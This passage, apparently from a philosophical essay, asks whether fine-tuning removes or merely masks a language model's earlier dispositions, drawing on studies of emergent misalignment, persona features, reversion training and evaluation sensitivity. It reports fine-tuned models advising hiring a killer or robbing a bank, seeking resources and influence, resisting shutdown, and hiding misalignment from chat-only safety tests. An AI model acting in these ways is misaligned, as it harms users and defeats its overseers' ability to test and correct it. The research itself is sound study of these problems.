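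More fundamentally, TuCo can't show that an old disposition has survived, because its split into components is exact for *any* fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning component is defined as whatever the old layers don't account for. Even if training had wiped out every trace of the help-desk model's friendliness, the calculation would still produce a friendly pre-training component, since it takes that component from a saved copy of the old model.

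### Moving internal states between the two models

As a language model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache and uses them to produce every later token. A fine-tuned model might therefore behave differently because it reads the conversation differently, or because it does something different with what it has read. To separate these possibilities, Loos and Eberle trained adapters for three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights, on 12 tasks each. They then had the original model answer from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model answer from the original's.

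| What the training taught | Old model with the new model's cache | New model with the old model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering in German | Mostly answers in German | Mostly stops answering in German |
| Reasoning step by step even when told not to (Llama) | Does it | Still does it |
| Extracting records in a set format | Can't do it | Can mostly still do it, if only the prompt's part of the cache is swapped |

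Habits and manners mostly moved with the cache, while skills mostly stayed in the weights. Some behaviour closer to a character trait, such as telling users what they want to hear, also moved with the cache, but often only when the researchers swapped the states for the answer itself as well. When they fine-tuned one model on bad medical advice, 7.2 per cent of its answers to other questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The original model gave no such answers by itself, but 4.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache.

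Much of the effect came from a few standard tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the default instructions and the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. The fine-tuning had apparently changed how the model processed these tokens, which affected everything it wrote afterwards. It is as if Anna became curt on hearing "good morning", before she knew what anyone wanted from her.

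The results in the last column of the table are more relevant to the help-desk model. When a model that always answered in German stopped doing so, its replies were still coming from the *fine-tuned* weights. Those weights could therefore still produce the old behaviour, which subtracting a saved change cannot show. But supplying the old cache adds the old model's reading of the conversation, as if Anna's earlier self had listened and her present self replied. The experiment therefore doesn't satisfy Tugby's removal test, because it does more than remove interference.

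The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and on whether the training changes all the weights or only an adapter. When Loos and Eberle trained an adapter at the rate used for their main experiments, the German answers vanished when the model worked from the old cache. At ten times that rate, 64 per cent of the answers were still in German, and at twenty times, 86 per cent. When they trained all the weights, about 60 per cent of the answers stayed German even at the original rate, and 97 per cent at three times that rate. At the highest rate for this full training, the old model answered in German only 21 per cent of the time when it worked from the new cache, so by then the habit lay mostly in how the model wrote.

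Gentle training may leave an earlier habit easy to bring back, while stronger training on the same examples may not. Loos and Eberle leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and broader tasks.

### Reversion, and a model that never had the trait

According to Nuti and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on artificial tasks usually forms "wrappers" around abilities the model already has, and that further fine-tuning easily removes the wrappers. Loos and Eberle describe a similar reversal from 2026, in a model that training had made terse. The model wrote long answers again when researchers replaced its cache for everything before the user's question with the original model's cache.

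Earlier behaviour that returns after further fine-tuning was not necessarily there all along. Further fine-tuning is itself a kind of learning, and the recovery test counts only a trait that returns without being learned again. If the company shows its curt model 500 warm replies and the model becomes warm, it may have learned to be warm a second time. The speed of the change would suggest that something had survived only if the model became warm faster than one that had never been warm.

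A suitable experiment would start with two copies of the same raw model. Researchers would train copy A to be warm and then to be curt. They would train copy B only to be curt, until it was as curt as A on every test. Then they would show both copies the same 50 warm replies. If A then replied warmly to 80 per cent of new customers and B to 20 per cent, something from A's warm period must have survived. If both reached 80 per cent, the warmth would probably come from abilities that both copies got from their original training, and A's reversion would not show whether its old trait had survived.

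The experiments on layers, components and caches compare a fine-tuned model with its predecessor, and none includes a copy like B. The comparison of loving Llamas suggests why B matters. With only a prompt, the ordinary model, which had not been specially trained to be loving, scored as high as the fine-tuned one. So if a loving model were later trained to be cold, and a prompt made it loving again, that would not be evidence that its old trait had survived.

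B would have the capacity for warm replies, because language models learn from text full of friendly people, but it would never have been disposed to give them. Handfield and Bird draw the same distinction with the person who could smoke but never does. The comparison with A is meant to distinguish a surviving disposition from that capacity. The comparison would fail only if the two copies ended up with exactly the same weights. No experiment could then tell them apart, and only someone who thinks, like Alvarez, that having a trait depends partly on the past could say that A was friendly and B was not.

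The tests would also have to look beyond ordinary conduct because, as Zare notes, hidden behaviour can survive the safety training meant to remove it.

### Disturbing a model and letting it go

Zare proposes a perturbation-and-release test to distinguish a stable disposition from a temporarily induced response. Researchers would push a model's internal states in some direction, for example towards coldness, for a while, then stop and see whether the model returned to its usual manner.

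A model's return to its earlier behavior after one brief push would show nothing, since any system drifts back when the pushing stops. Zare therefore requires a sustained push and recovery in situations that don't repeat the original prompt or any cue linked to reward. The researchers must also test a second model that behaves the same in ordinary evaluations but acquired that behavior through a different method, such as a prompt. If both models recover in the same way, the test doesn't distinguish between them.

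Comparing the two loving Llamas would be unfair, even though they scored almost the same, because the prompted one would have to recover in situations that don't contain its prompt. If it went back to being an ordinary Llama, that would show only that the prompt was missing. Zare's other suggestion, a model that has learned to respond to signs that it is being evaluated instead of to the reasons for behaving well, makes a fairer comparison.

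It is also unclear what would count as recovery in a plain language model. Pushing its internal states doesn't change its weights, so it would be back to normal in a new conversation, whatever its dispositions were. The push could have a lasting effect only within the same conversation, through the text the model had already written and the states in its cache. Zare herself says that the idea of a system being drawn back to a stable state is largely figurative for models without lasting memory or anything at stake. The test would make more sense for an agent that carries memories from one task to the next.

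Zare has not run the test, and she stresses that a vicious disposition can be as stable as a virtuous one. Researchers could push the help-desk model towards warmth and then stop. If it stayed warm for the rest of the conversation, its old friendliness might have resurfaced, or its own warm replies might be prompting more warmth. If it became curt again, the curtness would be well established, but its friendliness might remain. A model that was curt only because of an adapter would also become curt again, even though its original weights would still produce warm replies without the adapter.

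## Whether training one kind of conduct changes a model more widely

Suppose the company made its help-desk model curt by training it only on questions about late deliveries. If the training changed only how the model handles those questions, the model should be as warm as before to a customer who wants a refund or mentions that her father has died. If it changed a multi-track disposition such as friendliness, the model should also be curt about subjects that weren't in the training. People provide the same kind of evidence. The woman who learned to handle snakes and then confronted her landlord seemed to have gained something more general than ease with snakes, since nobody at the clinic had taught her about landlords.

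The further a change spreads, the better the evidence that training changed more than a narrow habit. Such a habit could carry over from complaints about refunds to complaints about late deliveries, because the two are similar. It would be a much worse explanation if the model also began to write colder short stories.

### From insecure code to hired killers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a much wider spread, which they named emergent misalignment. A later version of their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a news report from the Spanish outlet laSexta, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original hardly ever did.

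The researchers then asked questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers wanted, compared with none from the original model. One answer advised a woman who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a killer. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports a rate of 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

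Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether any fine-tuning would have this effect on a model. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each copy 44 of Betley's prompts. Only the copies trained on incorrect advice became broadly misaligned, and this happened in all eight fields. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

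Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that Betley's team ran another control, in which they presented the same insecure code as serving an educational purpose, and it had little effect. So the code alone did not cause the spread. Flawed code is helpful to a student who wants an example of a flaw, but harmful to someone who expects a working program. The training seems to have changed the model according to the kind of conduct the examples showed, much as the hermit's seventh meal was hospitality and not gluttony.

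The effect varies a lot between models. In a 2025 study that Kaplan summarises, nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent before. Kaplan also objects to tests like Betley's that use only eight questions. Sampling each question hundreds of times gives a precise rate for those eight, but it is little evidence of how the model would answer other questions.

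### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features, each tending to be active on a certain kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They added each feature to the original model's internal state to see whether it caused misalignment, then subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment stopped.

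Ten features passed both tests. The researchers call the strongest the "toxic persona" feature, and it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. In their view, making a bad character more active is an easy way to produce bad code, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

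This explanation gets some support from experiments in which researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it examples of them. Misalignment still spread, although a reward is just a number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

If the explanation is right, fine-tuning mostly strengthened something the model already had. The old, well-behaved character might still be there, with the bad one overriding it. Subtracting the toxic feature does suppress the misalignment, as it would if the old character were still there.

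But the researchers used the strongest push that left the model reasonably coherent, which may have done more than cancel the increase from fine-tuning. A large enough dose of a cheering drug might make Anna pleasant even if none of her old warmth was left. To satisfy Tugby's removal test, the researchers would have to return the feature to its level before fine-tuning and no further.

The toxic feature also accounts for only part of the change. Strengthening it makes a model recommend more crimes without making its factual answers less accurate, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features does make them less accurate. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers discouraged a model from using a selected group of features while they fine-tuned it. This prevented most of the misalignment at first, but the misalignment gradually returned with longer training. The researchers think the model can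 produce the same conduct in another way, so a single feature may not be the only thing keeping a model misaligned.

### Training the model back

Wang and colleagues found that a little more training almost eliminated the misalignment. They took the model that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 120 examples, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it instead on the same number of examples of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent.

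As with other quick reversions, this doesn't show that the good disposition had been there all along, and the misalignment might be just as easy to bring back. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour also remained above its original level after 180 rounds of training. Training on health advice had mainly suppressed the spread of misalignment beyond code, and the model trained that way was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

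Good conduct can therefore hide a bad disposition, and the reverse may also be true. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more widely. Safety training on chats made it look well behaved in chats, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks by itself as an agent, so testing it only in chats would have missed the remaining misalignment.

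Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned one model back and forth between risky and safe financial advice. At first, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. When they made the answer lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again.

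Their finding concerns a single model with 14 billion weights, so it doesn't refute the results for GPT-4o. But it shows that the speed of a recovery can depend on something as trivial as the length of the answers. If the help-desk model's curt replies were ten words long and its warm ones a hundred, a few warm examples might only teach it to write longer replies.

A different kind of retraining suggests that bad training can damage something in a model, not just cover it up. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on each of three sets of bad examples made a model worse at recognising its own writing. Training it to recognise its writing better reduced its misalignment in all three cases. Training in another skill helped only where the bad examples had weakened that skill. It did not help a model trained on bad medical advice, because that training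 had improved the skill.

If good conduct returns only when researchers rebuild a lost ability, the recovery requires a positive change, and the old disposition fails Tugby's test. But the evidence that recovery depends on the ability comes from comparing three sets of examples in one model, and rebuilding the ability may merely accompany whatever brings the good conduct back.

### Side effects that are hard to foresee

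It is surprising that training a model on insecure code can affect its advice about marriage, but the two are related, because both the code and the advice harm the person who asks for help. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions two stranger side effects: training on outdated names of birds can make a model answer as though it lived in the nineteenth century, and training on lists of numbers written by another model can give it that model's liking for a particular animal.

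Ye and colleagues built a system to search for more examples. It generated small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers, fine-tuned a model on them and checked whether some unrelated behaviour became more common. It used other models to judge whether each set looked natural and whether its effect was hard to predict. The system found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown.

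When machine learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 sets, they were right in 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent. We can't tell from the collection how often normal training has such effects, because the system deliberately searched for them. But the collection does show that a change can spread in ways that don't match any trait we have a word for. If a model answers complaints curtly and also starts to prefer owls, it has changed in more than one way, but its preference for owls is no evidence that it has become less friendly. For it to have become less friendly, the change must extend to other kinds of friendly conduct, such as how it responds to bad news.

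Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, tested for this more relevant kind of spread. They gave two models 1,000 everyday situations, each with four possible responses. In one, the model gets a party invitation, and a withdrawn response is to stay home to avoid bringing everyone down. The researchers trained one version of each model to pick withdrawn responses, another to pick suspicious ones and a third to pick healthy ones. During training, the models output only a number from 1 to 4.

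The withdrawn and suspicious versions then completed unfinished sentences more negatively and scored higher on questionnaires for depression or paranoia. They also differed from each other, so the training hadn't just made the models more negative in general. This is a little like Anna practising refusals on her course and then describing her neighbours differently.

The questionnaires are the weaker part of this evidence because the models had practised choosing numbered answers. Completing a sentence such as "I feel..." is further from the training. But the responses the models picked in training often included the thoughts behind an action, such as the fear of spoiling the party, so they had plenty of gloomy or suspicious language to learn from as well as actions.

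### How large a change a test can miss

If a test doesn't show curtness spreading, the training may have changed only a narrow habit, or the test may have been too weak to detect the spread. Kaplan tried to work out how large a change his own tests could miss.

He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all. He then tested them on non-medical questions. The main set had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and tested whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needed. A second set tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified, and a third whether it refused harmful requests. He compared each model with a copy trained only on correct medical advice, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from the effects of fine-tuning in general.

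To see how much the scores varied by chance, he also put every question to the same model twice. On the questions about resources, the two runs differed by more than chance should allow in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is about what one would expect when nothing has changed. From this kind of variation, he calculated the smallest change that his tests would detect 80 per cent of the time:

*smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error*

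The standard error measures how much a result would vary from one sample of questions to another. On the first two sets, the smallest detectable change ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of question. For harmful requests, where he had only 35 questions and no alternative wordings, it ranged from 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

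An earlier trial shows why the choice of questions matters as well as their number. A model trained entirely on harmful advice scored on average 2.6 points lower than the original across seven kinds of conduct, a difference within the range of chance. But its score on resources and influence fell by about 18 points. The training had spread to a new kind of conduct without affecting all of them equally, which the average alone would not show.

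Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned weights with this reasoning turned on and off. The table shows how many points the model's score on resources and influence changed, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
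| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75 per cent, the model seems unaffected when it reasons first, but it is much worse when it answers at once. The reasoning works like a mask over the new, self-interested disposition. It is an inner mask of sorts, because the model produces the reasoning itself. An operator can remove it by turning reasoning off. Choi could reply that the model is not disposed to be self-interested when reasoning is on, and Kittle could reply that it has different dispositions in different circumstances.

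It is less clear whether the old disposition has also survived. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Alternatively, reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to take effect again. If either explanation is right, some of the old disposition remains, and the model is like a woman who snaps when caught off guard but is kind if she has a moment to think. But reasoning might also let a model work out which answer is acceptable even if no tendency to give that answer has survived. Even replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots seemed to hide some of the change, though this result was less certain.

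Readings from inside the model moved steadily with the share of harmful answers, even where the model's conduct with reasoning on did not. But training on correct advice had already moved the reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful answers then did, without making the model behave worse. A large internal change is therefore poor evidence of a change in character unless researchers compare it with the effect of harmless training.

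### A model's account of itself

Asking the fine-tuned model whether it is still friendly may not be a reliable test. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar compared 12 models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did in nine sets of tests. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no relation to their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking what AI agents in general would do gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.28, so the models' answers about themselves seem to reflect general knowledge of AI systems. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

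Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own past behaviour. The training made the models much better at predicting one narrow tendency, answering yes, but it also changed that tendency. It changed most in Llama-3.3-70B, which, they write, "partly describes the model it used to be".

As the paper labels its figures, Llama's predictions after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.74 with its old behaviour and 0.93 with its new behaviour, so they fitted the new model better. They also fitted the old model because the training records came from it. A description can outlast the conduct it describes because the model has learned the description separately. If the help-desk model's training included the sentence "I am a warm and patient assistant", it might go on producing that sentence after it had lost every disposition to be warm or patient.

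Anna's friends should be similarly careful if she insists that she is still a friendly person, since she may be remembering what people used to say about her. Her report that she is glad to see the neighbour this morning is different, because it concerns a feeling she has now rather than how she tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar gap in models. When they trained Llama to predict features of its next answer, its accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but its predictions about its general tendencies hardly improved. The comparison with Anna is limited, though, because she can feel gladness as well as talk about it.

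### Telling a general mask from a lost disposition

If a model trained to be curt about late deliveries also becomes curt about bereavements, something general has changed, but its earlier friendliness may remain. A hormone that made all company tiring would make Anna curt at work, at home and at parties, even if whatever made her warm were intact. A strongly active persona could have the same effect in a model. Widespread curtness is therefore evidence against a change in only a surface habit, but it doesn't show whether the friendliness is lost or masked, since both can have equally broad effects.

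To separate them, researchers would have to find the general factor, undo its change and see what comes back. They could extend the comparison between copy A, which was once warm, and copy B, which never was. Before making A curt, they would give it a peculiarity that B lacks, such as special patience with customers who apologise for asking. They would then train both copies to be curt about late deliveries only, and check that the curtness had spread equally far in each. Next, they would return the relevant features to their levels before the curt training, and no further.

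If A became warm again and was once more especially patient with people who apologise, while B did not, A's old disposition had probably survived behind a general mask. If A stayed curt, its friendliness might be gone, or other features might now be producing the curtness, as happened with the misalignment in *BLOCK-EM*. The researchers would have to look for other features that had changed before concluding that none of the friendliness was left.

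They would also have to report the smallest difference they could detect. Suppose A had shown its special patience in 70 of 100 suitable conversations before the curt training, and the test could reliably detect a difference of 8 points. If A now showed it in 60 and B in 12, the difference would be far too large to be chance. If A showed it in 15 and B in 12, the test could not show whether A had kept a trace of its old patience. Asking four times as many questions would lower the detectable difference to 4 points, which would still be too large to confirm a real difference of 3.
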